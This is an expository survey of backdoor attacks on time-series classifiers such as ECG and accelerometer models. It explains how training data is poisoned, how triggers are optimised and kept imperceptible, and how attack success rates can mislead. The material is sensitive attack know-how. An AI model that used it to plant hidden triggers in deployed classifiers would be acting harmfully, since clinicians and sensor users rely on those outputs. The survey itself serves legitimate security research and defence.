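# Imperceptible and generated backdoor triggers for time-series classifiers

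## What is a backdoor trigger in a time-series classifier?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage of a beating heart or the acceleration of a wrist. A time-series classifier assigns one label to a whole sequence. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a classifier. The backdoored classifier labels ordinary signals correctly, so its user has little reason to distrust it. When a signal contains a particular change, called the trigger, the classifier outputs a label the attacker chose. Most research on backdoors concerns images and text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, still described attacks on real-valued time series as under-explored.

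### The task and the models

In a simple example, an electrode records a heartbeat's voltage at regular intervals, producing a single row of numbers called a univariate series. The classifier takes this series and outputs either "normal" or the name of a disorder. ECG5000, an electrocardiogram dataset used repeatedly in this literature, contains series of 140 values, each belonging to one of five classes.

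An accelerometer on the wrist records movement along three axes at once, which produces a multivariate time series. The R documentation page *Epilepsy* describes a dataset of such recordings, in which six participants wore the sensor on the dominant wrist and acted out four activities. Each recording has 206 time steps and three channels, one per axis. In general, a series X is a table of T time steps by M channels, and the classifier is a function f with adjustable weights θ that maps X to a label y.

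Four families of neural network recur in the experiments. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, process the series one step at a time, updating an internal state at each step. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series and pool the responses. Temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) also use filters, but keep a separate representation of every time step. Attention-based networks learn how much weight to give each part of the series. The one Huang and colleagues test, DynamicConv, adds this weighting to a TCN.

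### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) traces the basic method to BadNets, an attack on images of handwritten digits. BadNets stamped a small checkerboard on a tenth of the training images and then succeeded on 99% of stamped test images.

In a heartbeat classifier, for example, the attacker picks some of the training series, often at random, and adds the trigger to each of them, such as a faint ripple along the whole beat. The attacker also changes their labels to the target label, "normal", regardless of what the beats show. Someone then trains the classifier on the mixture of clean and altered series in the usual way. It learns to classify ordinary heartbeats, but also to label beats with the ripple "normal". Once the classifier is in use, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the ripple to a new beat.

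Huang and colleagues write the training objective as one sum with two losses:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(X,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde X),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here D is the training set, X̃ is the series with its trigger, and ỹ is the attacker's label. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the given label. The first loss keeps the classifier accurate on clean signals. Without it, the model could give every input the target label. The second loss trains the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. For both losses to be small, the model must distinguish X from X̃, even when a person looking at the plot would miss the trigger. Attackers therefore usually cap the trigger's amplitude and prefer smooth shapes, and they look for a pattern that the network can still learn within those limits.

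The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The sum as written pairs every clean series with a triggered copy, so the rate is 50%. Huang and colleagues use this rate in their experiments and call it an ideal scenario for the attacker. Jiang and colleagues set the rate at 10%, so the second loss covers only the series chosen for poisoning.

In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the goal more strictly, as maximizing the probability that, for the same input, the model gives the true label without the trigger and the target label with it. A network can't be trained on this quantity directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so they too use a sum of two losses. But as a definition of success, it rules out a degenerate solution that appears in their own results.

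A triggered signal is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which also uses a small change to the input to make a classifier give the wrong label. But an adversarial example exploits a weakness that arises from ordinary training without tampering, while a trigger exploits an association that the attacker planted in the model.

A backdoor trigger is harder to distinguish from an adversarial example when the attacker computes a new trigger for each input. Huang and colleagues optimise the trigger for every test series against the backdoored model, and two of the rival attacks they test, FGSM and PGD, are standard methods for making adversarial examples. Some of the success of such triggers might come from the model's ordinary weakness to adversarial examples rather than from the backdoor. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to run the same procedure against a clean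 copy of the network.

### Who trains the model, and who sees the signals

Whether a trigger needs to be hard to see depends on who can inspect it. Jiang and colleagues test their attack, TSBA, which uses a neural network to generate triggers, under two threat models (sets of assumptions about what the attacker controls).

Under the first, the attacker has the training data, trains the classifier and releases it. The victim downloads a finished model from an untrusted source or pays a service to train one. Huang and colleagues assume this case throughout. Nobody else sees the triggered training series, so their appearance cannot reveal the attack. The victim can test the model on private validation data, so the attacker cares about accuracy on clean signals. Triggered signals reach the victim only when the model is in use, and only a person or program watching the incoming data might notice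 them.

Under the second, the attacker poisons some data and the victim does the training. Before training, the victim can plot every series or run a detection method over all of them, so the trigger has to escape notice then as well as later, when the attacker uses it. The victim can also check the labels. A cardiologist who finds a disordered beat labeled "normal" will suspect an error even if the trigger is too small to see. The attacker also loses control over how the classifier learns, though Jiang and colleagues allow that the attacker may know which architecture the victim uses.

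Dong and colleagues study a variant in which the attacker obtains a model that someone else trained honestly and changes its weights using an unrelated dataset, without knowing anything about the original training data. Even a victim who has the original training set and inspects it carefully will find no triggers, because it contains none. As in the first threat model, a trigger's visibility matters only when the attacker uses it.

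### Static and sample-specific triggers, one label or many

A static trigger has the same pattern on every input. Jiang and colleagues include a powerline hum, like the one recording devices leave in electrocardiograms, which is repeated along the whole series and added to it value by value. Huang and colleagues replace a segment of 15 time steps with random noise. Both papers' tables label these triggers "static", although one is an additive trigger across the whole signal and the other overwrites a short segment.

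An attacker computes a sample-specific trigger, which many papers call dynamic, separately for each input. Its main advantage to the attacker is that the inputs share no fixed pattern. A defender who discovers a static trigger can search every input for it and remove it, but Jiang and colleagues argue that a defender who has found several sample-specific triggers still cannot remove the rest without the network that generated them. To use such triggers, the attacker must run that network, or an optimisation, on every signal they want to alter, whereas a static trigger needs only a stored pattern.

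Attacks also differ in their target labels. In a single-label attack, all triggered inputs should get the same label. In a random-label attack, the experimenter draws a wrong label for each input, and the trigger must make the classifier output that label. One static pattern cannot do this, so Huang and colleagues use a different segment for each target label in their static attack. They consider random labels the harder test, and expect that a method that does well on it will surely do better with a single label. Their results mostly agree, but on UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, their attack FreqBack succeeds against DynamicConv on 97.7% of triggered test inputs with random labels and on 94.0% with a single label.

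### The archives and their size

Most of the datasets in these experiments come from public collections. The UCR archive, at the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) expanded it to 128, all univariate, each with a fixed split into training and test series. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) introduced a multivariate counterpart, the University of East Anglia's UEA archive, with 30 datasets. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) enlarged the UEA collection to 133 and renamed it Multiverse. The backdoor studies of 2022 to 2025 predate that expansion.

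Many of these datasets are tiny. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) and *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (2020) list the standard splits of the first six datasets below, and Jiang and colleagues list those of the last two. The final column is calculated from these splits.

| Dataset | Classes | Training series | Test series | Series poisoned at a 10% rate |
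|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 3 | 15 | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 4 | 16 | 306 | 1 or 2 |
| BirdChicken | 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Coffee | 2 | 28 | 28 | about 3 |
| BasicMotions | 4 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 137 | 138 | about 14 |
| ECG5000 | 5 | 500 | 4,500 | 50 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 8,926 | 7,711 | about 893 |

So on BirdChicken, the classifier learns the backdoor from two series. The count varies between studies because researchers often redraw the split between training and test data. Jiang and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data at a time. If they pooled BirdChicken's 40 series, about four carried the trigger in each round. Huang and colleagues train on 220 of the 275 Epilepsy series and test on the other 55.

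Small test sets also make results coarse. One series in BirdChicken's standard test set accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. Dau and colleagues describe a researcher who could not reproduce their published figures for a simple deterministic classifier and found differences of up to 6% on some datasets. The figures differed because one side had rounded the data to six decimals and the other to eight, which often changed the result for only one case.

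They also warn about the choice of datasets. As an illustration, they invented a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat a standard baseline on 20 out of 20 datasets, but won on 19 of the 85 then in the archive. Backdoor studies use few datasets. Jiang and colleagues used 13, and Huang and colleagues used eight. Nothing suggests that either group picked favourable ones, but with so few datasets, a gap of a few points between two attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

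### What the attack success rate counts

Two numbers summarize nearly every experiment. The first, clean accuracy, is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. It is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of the same network trained without a backdoor. On KickvsPunch, a two-class dataset with 16 training series, Jiang and colleagues' clean models reach only 51 to 54%, so a backdoored model that matches them is barely better than random guessing.

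The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a single-label attack, this definition leaves open whether to count test inputs that already belong to the target class. Counting them can produce a respectable ASR even if the trigger has no effect.

Suppose that ten of BirdChicken's 20 test series belong to the target class, and that a clean classifier is 90% accurate in each class. If a trigger with no effect is added to all 20 series, the classifier still gives the target label to nine of the ten series in the target class and, by mistake, to one of the other ten. That is ten out of 20, an ASR of 50% without any backdoor. The ASR doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, as long as it is the same in both classes. At 70%, the classifier would give the target label to seven series correctly and three by mistake.

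More generally, let p be the share of test inputs in the target class, r the rate at which those inputs get the target label when they carry the trigger, and q the rate at which all other triggered inputs get it. Then

$$\text{ASR} = p\,r + (1-p)\,q$$

and only q measures the attack. With two equal classes and r = 1, an ASR of 80% means that the trigger changed the outcome for 60% of the inputs it was supposed to change. Skewed classes move the floor. *Timage* (2019) points out that the test set of Chinatown, another UCR dataset, has 95 series of one class and 250 of the other. There a useless trigger and a perfectly accurate model would yield an ASR of 28% or 72%, depending on which class the attacker targets. Random-label attacks escape the problem, since the target is always a wrong label. On two-class data, a useless trigger then scores no more than the model's ordinary error rate.

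Jiang and colleagues do not state whether they count inputs from the target class. Their simplest static trigger, a fixed pattern at the start of the series, scores 48 to 52% on BirdChicken across three networks, which is about what a trigger with no effect would score if they do. Yet the same trigger scores about 47% on ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, and 52 to 57% on ArabicDigits, which has ten. If those classes are roughly equal in size, a trigger with no effect should score only about 14% and 10%. The base rate therefore cannot explain all of these scores, and they remain hard to interpret.

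Judging by the decimals in their ASRs, the other two studies probably left out the target class. Huang and colleagues test on 80 series in Eye, a two-class dataset of brain recordings, but their single-label ASRs of 83.9, 87.1 and 90.3% are not multiples of one eightieth. They match 26, 27 and 28 out of 31. The ASRs that Dong and colleagues report on Coffee, such as 30.8 and 84.6%, match 4 and 11 out of 13, although the test set has 28 series.

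Leaving out the target class removes the inflated floor, but a model that gives every input the target label still has an ASR of 100%. Its clean accuracy equals the target class's share of the test set. Results that look like this appear repeatedly in Dong and colleagues' table. With MACNN, one of their four networks, all five triggers on BirdChicken give an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 50%, down from 85%. Every trigger also gives an ASR of 100% on TwoPatterns, which has four classes, and on Haptics, which has five, with clean accuracies of 25.9% and 19.5% respectively. A user who ran any of these models on a few clean signals would notice that something was wrong.

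## What makes a change to a time series visible?

Clean accuracy and ASR measure how a backdoored model behaves, not whether anyone would notice the trigger. Visibility depends on the signal as much as on the trigger. A faint ripple that can't be seen in a recording of someone running would stand out if the same person were sitting still.

In what follows, x₁, …, x_T is a univariate series and δ₁, …, δ_T an additive trigger, so an observer sees x_t + δ_t.

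### How large the change is

The amplitude bound limits the largest change at any time step:

$$|\delta_t| \le \varepsilon = c\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min}) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Jiang and colleagues set c to 0.1 and compute the range separately for each series. Two other measures average over the whole series. RMS gives the typical size of the trigger, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal's energy with the trigger's, in decibels:

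$$\text{RMS}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2}, \qquad \text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}{\sum_t \delta_t^2}$$

A change of 10% of a series' range can be large relative to its standard deviation. A sine wave of amplitude A has a range of 2A and a standard deviation of A/√2, or about 0.71A, so 10% of its range is 0.2A, or 28% of its standard deviation. A trigger that stays at this bound throughout gives an SNR of only 11 dB.

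The range also depends on just two values, the highest and the lowest. Suppose a sine wave between −1 and 1 is measured 140 times, and a loose electrode makes one measurement jump to 3. The range doubles from 2 to 4, which doubles the allowance at all 140 time steps, but the standard deviation rises by less than 6%.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) used a fixed bound of 0.1 in the data's own units, which they chose heuristically after earlier work on images. For a sine wave scaled to unit variance, 0.1 is 3.5% of the range. Two studies that both report a bound of 0.1 may therefore allow changes that differ almost threefold if one measures the bound in the data's units and the other as a fraction of the range.

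An amplitude bound ignores how long a change lasts, so a single spike and a constant shift can both reach it. RMS depends on duration, but not on where the change falls. Over 100 time steps, a shift of 0.1 at every step has the same RMS as a single spike of 1.0. The two also have the same SNR when added to the same signal. SNR can also mislead when a signal swings widely for half the recording and then lies flat, because the overall SNR may be high even though nothing masks the trigger in the flat half. Subtracting the signal's mean before computing SNR matters too, because a temperature series in kelvin would otherwise have a very high SNR however little the temperature varied.

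### How rough the change is

Shuffling a trigger's values in time leaves its largest value, its RMS and its SNR exactly as they were, but it turns a gentle wave into static. To capture the difference, one can measure the energy of the steps between neighbouring values (first differences) or of the changes in those steps (second differences):

$$R_1(\delta)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)^2, \qquad R_2(\delta)=\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}(\delta_{t-1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t+1})^2$$

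In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found no such measure for time series in the literature and adapted one from the penalties that drawing software uses to keep curves smooth. Their measure is the same as R₂ except for the divisor. R₂ is zero for any straight line, so it misses a steady drift of any size. R₁ is nonzero for a drift but zero for a constant offset.

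Both measures mix roughness with size. Pialla and colleagues note that a sine wave's score rises with its amplitude, and that clipping one of their perturbations made it "smoother" by making it smaller. *SmoothFool* (2019), a study of images, corrects for this by dividing roughness by the perturbation's power. For a series, the equivalent is dividing R₁ or R₂ by the squared RMS. White noise, in which every value is independent of the others, then scores about 2 on R₁ and 6 on R₂, and a trigger that flips between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step scores about 4 and 16. These scores still depend on the sampling rate, since recording the same smooth curve twice as often halves each step and cuts R₁ to about a quarter. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that there is still no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations.

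Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself shifted by one time step:

$$\rho_1(x)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t+1}-\bar x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar x)^2}$$

The lag-one autocorrelation, ρ₁, is near 1 for a slowly varying series, near 0 for white noise and near −1 for a series that flips at every step. Expanding the square in R₁ shows that, for a trigger with mean zero, R₁ divided by the squared RMS is approximately 2(1 − ρ₁), so this ratio and ρ₁ carry the same information. Autocorrelation has no units, which makes it easy to compare a trigger with the signal under it, but scaling a trigger does not change its autocorrelation. It also averages over the whole series, so one short glitch in a long recording barely changes it.

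### A worked example

An artificial signal makes it possible to calculate how much shape matters. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh random noise:

$$x_t = 0.95\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

If the series has mean zero and unit variance, the noise e_t has variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.95, so the series wanders slowly up and down. Someone who knows the coefficient can predict each value as 0.95 times the one before, with error e_t.

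Now add a trigger with mean zero and an RMS of 0.1 that is independent of the signal. The SNR is 20 dB and the total variance rises by 1%, whatever the trigger's shape. The prediction error becomes e_t + δ_t − 0.95δ_{t−1}. If ρ is the trigger's own lag-1 autocorrelation, the variance of that error is

$$0.0975 + 0.01\,\big(1 + 0.95^2 - 2\times 0.95\,\rho\big)$$

White noise has a ρ of 0, so it adds 0.019 to the variance, a rise of 19.5%. A trigger with the same autocorrelation as the signal has a ρ of 0.95, so it adds just under 0.001, a rise of 1%.

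Whether such a rise stands out depends on the length of the series. A variance estimated from n independent, normally distributed errors has a relative sampling error of √(2/n), which is about 6% for 500 points and 14% for 100. The last two columns of the table give the rise as a multiple of that sampling error.

| Trigger with RMS 0.1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Rise in prediction-error variance | Multiple at 500 points | Multiple at 100 points |
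|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips sign at every step | −1 | 39% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| White noise | 0 | 19.5% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Sine wave with a period of 8 steps | 0.71 | 5.7% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Same autocorrelation as the signal | 0.95 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose a defender raises an alarm whenever the variance is more than two sampling errors above its clean value. The alarm goes off for about 3% of clean series. It catches the white-noise trigger in about four out of five series of 500 points but in only three out of ten series of 100 points. An ECG5000 series has 140 points. At that length, the trigger raises the variance by 1.6 sampling errors, so the alarm would usually miss it.

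The trigger with matching autocorrelation sets off the alarm hardly more often than a clean series does. The series would need 180,000 points for the 1% rise this trigger causes to reach three sampling errors, compared with about 470 for a white-noise trigger. A more sophisticated test would not help much. If the trigger is also normally distributed and autoregressive, adding it to the clean series produces another autoregressive series with the same coefficient and a standard deviation 0.5% larger.

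Checking the autocorrelation directly is less sensitive than the prediction-error test. White noise lowers the signal's lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.95 to 0.94, but with 500 points the estimate has a sampling error of about 0.014, which is larger than the drop. The prediction-error test also uses the defender's knowledge of how noisy the clean signal is, which the autocorrelation cancels out.

The example's most generous assumption is that the defender knows the exact coefficient and clean error variance of a signal whose statistics stay the same throughout. If noise levels already differ by 20% between electrodes or patients, the white-noise trigger no longer stands out at any length. In *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar call separating a signal from what someone has added to it the primary challenge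 in detecting adversarial series.

Whether the trigger is independent of the signal also matters. A trigger equal to a tenth of the signal at every step has the same RMS and autocorrelation as the trigger in the last row of the table, but it makes every prediction error 10% larger and so raises the error variance by 21%. Trigger generators compute δ from x, so their triggers need not behave like the independent ones in the table. People may do something similar to this test when they follow a curve and notice fuzz on it, but the test is not a model of human eyesight.

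### Why a short series leaves little room

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, while an ECG5000 heartbeat has 140. More values give an attacker more small changes to combine. If a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w_t, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to ε Σ|w_t|. With weights of similar size and the same ε, the maximum shift is about 22 times as large for the image as for the heartbeat.

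Ismail Fawaz and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they attacked a residual network, a nonlinear deep convolutional model, on 85 UCR datasets. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and the dataset with the shortest series, ItalyPowerDemand with 24 time steps, was the second hardest. They too attribute this to fewer points leaving less room for perturbation. Length can't be the only reason, since three of the six hardest datasets were simulated. Jiang and colleagues argue similarly that with few dimensions and few degrees of freedom, a backdoor trigger can hardly be effective without becoming easier to notice.

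Requiring a trigger to be smooth further limits how it can vary. An unconstrained trigger on 140 time steps has 140 adjustable values. A trigger made only of a constant and waves with periods of at least 20 steps has 15, one for the constant and two for the sine and cosine at each of seven frequencies.

People also look at images and time series differently. A value in an image is the brightness of one pixel among thousands, while a value in a plotted series is the height of a line, which the eye compares with the heights on either side. On a plot 400 pixels tall, a bound of 10% of the range lets the line move by up to 40 pixels. Pialla and colleagues argue that single-pixel attacks have no stealthy counterpart in time series, because a single point must take an extreme value to change the label. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series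 Classification with Local Perturbations*, liken changing one time step to changing a whole row or column of pixels. Wang, Du and colleagues, who attack recurrent networks, also list the high visual sensitivity of time series among the obstacles.

However, while almost anyone can see that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, few people can look at a spectrograph of coffee beans and tell whether a small bump belongs there. Pialla and colleagues make this point about class labels, and it applies to triggers too. A figure that overlays the clean and triggered series shows differences that a defender, who has only the triggered one, would have no reason to suspect.

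### What the signal's own structure rules out

Many signals have regularities that a defender can check without the clean version. If a signal repeats every P time steps, subtracting the value from one period earlier removes most of it. Suppose the repetition is exact except for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference then contains noise with a variance of 0.005. A trigger with an RMS of 0.1 that varies independently from one cycle to the next adds a variance of 0.02, four times as much, even though it may have been 20 dB below the signal before the subtraction. A trigger that repeats with the signal's period cancels out, so the defender has to compare the shape of the cycle with other recordings. The defender also needs other recordings when a series holds a single heartbeat, because it has no second cycle for comparison.

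Changes are even easier to see in flat stretches. An appliance that is switched off draws no power for hours, so any ripple large enough to show up on a plot stands out. If the meter records only whole watts, a reading of 0.4 watts reveals the change even without a plot.

Sensors also have limits. A household meter without solar panels shouldn't report negative consumption, and an accelerometer that has reached its maximum produces peaks with flat tops. Attacks from image research don't necessarily respect such limits. When Pialla and colleagues adapted one of them, the Carlini and Wagner attack, they dropped its requirement that every value lie between 0 and 1, because time series have no common bounds. Any particular sensor still has its own bounds, however.

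In multivariate data, each channel limits how an attacker can change the others without being noticed. A motionless accelerometer measures only gravity, so its three axes must have a combined magnitude of 1 g. If gravity lies along one axis, adding 0.1 g to that axis gives 1.1 g, which a sensor at rest should not measure. Adding 0.1 g to a perpendicular axis instead gives a magnitude of only 1.005 g, though it would imply that the sensor had tilted by almost six degrees. Correlation between channels works like autocorrelation in time. If two channels of unit variance have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a variance of 0.1, and adding an independent trigger with an RMS of 0.1 to one channel raises that variance by 10%. Adding the same trigger to both channels leaves the difference unchanged.

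### How adversarial-example research defines a small change

Adversarial examples also have to stay close to the original signal, so researchers who study them have had to define closeness for time series. The usual definition comes from images and limits the l_p norm of the change. With p = ∞, this limit is the amplitude bound. With p = 2, the norm is the RMS of the change multiplied by √T, and with p = 0 it is the number of time steps that differ.

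The choice of norm affects how the change looks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adapted two attacks from images, FGSM and BIM. FGSM calculates at each time step whether a higher or lower value would increase the classifier's error, and moves the value by ε in that direction. Unless the gradient is zero at some time steps, the RMS of the change is as large as the bound permits. BIM takes many small steps and clips the total change at ±ε. Pialla and colleagues found that this clipping often produces a sawtooth between the two limits, which is easy to spot on a smooth series.

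Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, restrict the number of changed time steps instead. For an LSTM on UWave, they report that their method lowered an automatic detector's detection rate from 90.9% to 6.8%. But a person might notice a few isolated changes, if Pialla and colleagues are right about single points.

**Smoothness penalties.** Pialla and colleagues add a price for jumps. Their attack, SGM, looks for a perturbation r that minimises

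$$-\mu\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),\,f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\lVert r\rVert_2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|r_t-r_{t+1}|$$

The first term rewards a change in the classifier's output probabilities, measured by D_KL. The second keeps the perturbation small, and the third, the fused lasso, penalizes every difference between neighbouring values. Without the third term (λ = 0), the attack fooled an InceptionTime network, a deep convolutional classifier, more often on almost all of the 128 UCR datasets. On Beef and Car, success fell as λ rose. Spikes and sawtooth patterns apparently help to fool a network, so smoothness lowers the attack's success rate.

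The fused lasso penalises only some of what a viewer would call rough. It suppresses a sawtooth, because every rise and fall adds to the penalty, but it does not distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual climb of the same height. A climb from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty whether it takes one step or ten. R₁ squares each step before summing, so it is ten times larger for the single step than for ten equal steps.

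**Statistical features.** Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, replace the distance between two series with the distance between their summary statistics. For each feature S_i, such as the mean, they require

$$\lVert S_i(X_{\text{adv}})-S_i(X)\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_i$$

where the norm picks out the channel with the largest discrepancy. Their reason is that l_p norms fail to respect the boundaries between classes. In the ChlorineConcentration data, some series from different classes lie within an l_2 distance of 0.3 of each other, and FGSM's average perturbation was also about 0.3. A short distance doesn't prove that a perturbed series has crossed into another class, because direction matters too. But it does show that a bound which sounds strict can be as wide as the gap between two classes.

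They started with nine features, including autocorrelation, and dropped those their optimiser could not match reliably. The final set was the mean, the standard deviation, the RMS and either skewness or kurtosis, two measures of a distribution's shape. None of these depends on the order of the values, so a heartbeat with its 140 measurements shuffled would satisfy the constraint. The rough and smooth triggers of the worked example would satisfy it almost equally well, since both raise the standard deviation by 0.5%. RMS adds little, because the mean and the standard deviation already determine it. The attack computes each feature channel by channel, so breaking the link between two channels does not affect the constraint. The results probably look plausible partly because of the constraint and partly because the attack builds them as a low-degree polynomial of the original signal.

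**Dynamic time warping.** A small shift in time can produce a large pointwise difference. The series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same peak one step apart, yet their squared Euclidean distance is 2. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one time step match several in the other series. It fills a table in which

$$D(s,t) = (x_s - z_t)^2 + \min\big(D(s-1,t-1),\; D(s,t-1),\; D(s-1,t)\big)$$

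Here x and z are the two series, the squared difference measures the mismatch between two matched values, and the last cell, D(T,T), is the smallest total mismatch of any alignment. It is 0 for the two short series.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a bound on DTW distance allows every perturbed series that the same bound on squared Euclidean distance allows, as well as some that it excludes. Their attack targets these additional series with a loss function that favors a small distance along a chosen alignment and a large Euclidean distance.

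A wider set is not necessarily less visible. Belkhouja and colleagues show that an extreme alignment, which matches one time step with a great many, yields a series that no longer resembles the original, and they exclude such alignments. An observer may also check the timing itself, as when a cardiologist looks for a beat that comes too early. DTW suits gestures, which people perform at different speeds, better than signals whose rhythm doctors use for diagnosis.

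None of these definitions guarantees that the perturbed series still belongs to its original class. Pialla and colleagues checked SGM's output with a DTW nearest-neighbour classifier. On most datasets, the classifier usually gave the perturbed series the same label as the original. On three, including MelbournePedestrian, it put every perturbed series into a single class.

### Are smooth or fast changes harder to see?

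The penalties above are based on the belief that smooth changes are hard to notice. *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022), the conference paper that Pialla and colleagues later expanded, claimed that smooth perturbations are harder to see. In the longer version, they plotted one series from Beef under several attacks. SGM's perturbation had the largest l_2 norm and was the only one they could not see. They also trained a small network to distinguish original from perturbed series, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM and 54.5% for SGM, compared with 50% for guessing.

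*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) had made a similar argument about images. Natural images are locally smooth, so a perturbation that isn't smooth can become visible when the image is magnified. Jiang and colleagues likewise criticise their static hum for looking like a sawtooth and praise their generator's triggers for being smooth.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, consider fast oscillation less perceptible than slow components such as level shifts and square waves. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates its changes on a local segment and filters slow components out of the perturbation, with a cut-off chosen to remove waves with a period longer than eight time steps. SFAttack had smaller l_2 and DTW distances and less low-frequency energy than six other attacks, including SGM. On an ECG dataset with a TCN, for example, its low-frequency score was 2.27, against 4.10 to 5.49 for the others.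 This score is weak evidence that the changes are harder to see, because filtering out slow components lowers it whether or not people notice a difference. Like Pialla and colleagues, Gu and colleagues support their perceptual claim with plots and did not test viewers.

Some of the disagreement comes from grouping different shapes together. A square wave has long, slow plateaus but also abrupt jumps, so the fact that people notice square waves isn't evidence that they would notice a gentle drift. Similarly, the fact that a sawtooth looks ugly when it swings between the full limits of the bound isn't evidence that an oscillation a tenth as large would look ugly too.

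How visible a trigger is depends on the signal, as the autoregressive example shows. With the coefficient of 0.95, an independent trigger made only of waves with periods shorter than eight steps raises the prediction-error variance by more than 5.7%, and by about 25% if it spreads its energy evenly over those waves. A constant offset of 0.1 raises it far less. The offset is also hard to see in the signal's average, which naturally varies by about 0.27 between recordings of 500 points.

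If the signal is instead white noise of unit variance, the offset is easier to detect than the white-noise trigger. The average of 500 points has a sampling error of only 0.045, so the offset is more than two sampling errors from zero. The trigger, with an RMS of 0.1, raises the variance by 1%, which is well below the variance's 6% sampling error. In both cases, the less visible change is the one that more closely resembles the signal's existing variation.

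Pialla and colleagues' view is therefore most plausible for signals that vary slowly and differ from one another in level or overall shape, such as the spectrographs of coffee beans. A small bump in a spectrograph looks like an ordinary difference between samples, whereas rapid, jagged noise is not normally present. Gu and colleagues' view better fits signals that fluctuate rapidly around a stable baseline, such as the speech sounds in Phoneme, another of their datasets, or the acceleration of a wrist in vigorous motion.

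Whether a fine ripple or a slow drift is harder to see in an electrocardiogram can depend on the recording. Electrical interference helps hide a ripple, and a baseline that moves with the patient's breathing helps hide a drift. If the hospital's software has filtered out both the interference and the baseline movement, both kinds of change are easier to see.

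## How is an additive trigger optimised?

A change that blends into a signal is useless to an attacker if the classifier can't learn to react to it. An optimised trigger comes from a search, among all the changes within the amplitude bound, for one that moves the model's output towards the attacker's label. For a series x_i, a target label ỹ_i and a model with weights θ, the search solves

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

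The attacker then trains the model on clean and triggered series, with a separate loss for each. The best trigger depends on the model's weights, and the best weights depend on the triggers in the training data. Optimising both is therefore a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside the other.

This formulation gives every series its own trigger. For a static trigger, the attacker looks for a single δ that minimises the total loss over all series. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on classifiers of encrypted network traffic. The attack starts with a handmade trigger of padded packets and refines it with a method for universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many inputs.

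### Updating the trigger and the model in turn

Solving exactly for both the triggers and the model's weights would mean repeating the trigger search for every series after each small change to the weights. Attackers instead alternate between computing triggers with the model fixed and training the model with the triggers fixed. Huang and colleagues run three such rounds for every attack they test, training the model until it converges in each round.

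Recomputing the trigger during training matters because a trigger computed against the clean model exploits patterns that model already responds to. Training changes the weights, so a different perturbation of the same series may then have a stronger effect.

Adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples, uses almost the same loop. The defender computes perturbations that fool the current model, then trains the model to give the perturbed inputs their true labels, so the two steps work against each other. In a backdoor attack, both steps lower the same loss. Huang and colleagues argue that, because of this, their procedure quickly finds the optimal trigger. But alternating steps can settle on a trigger and a model that neither step can improve alone, even if a better pair exists. Their ablation varies the frequency term in their objective but not the number of rounds,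 so it doesn't show how much the second and third rounds add.

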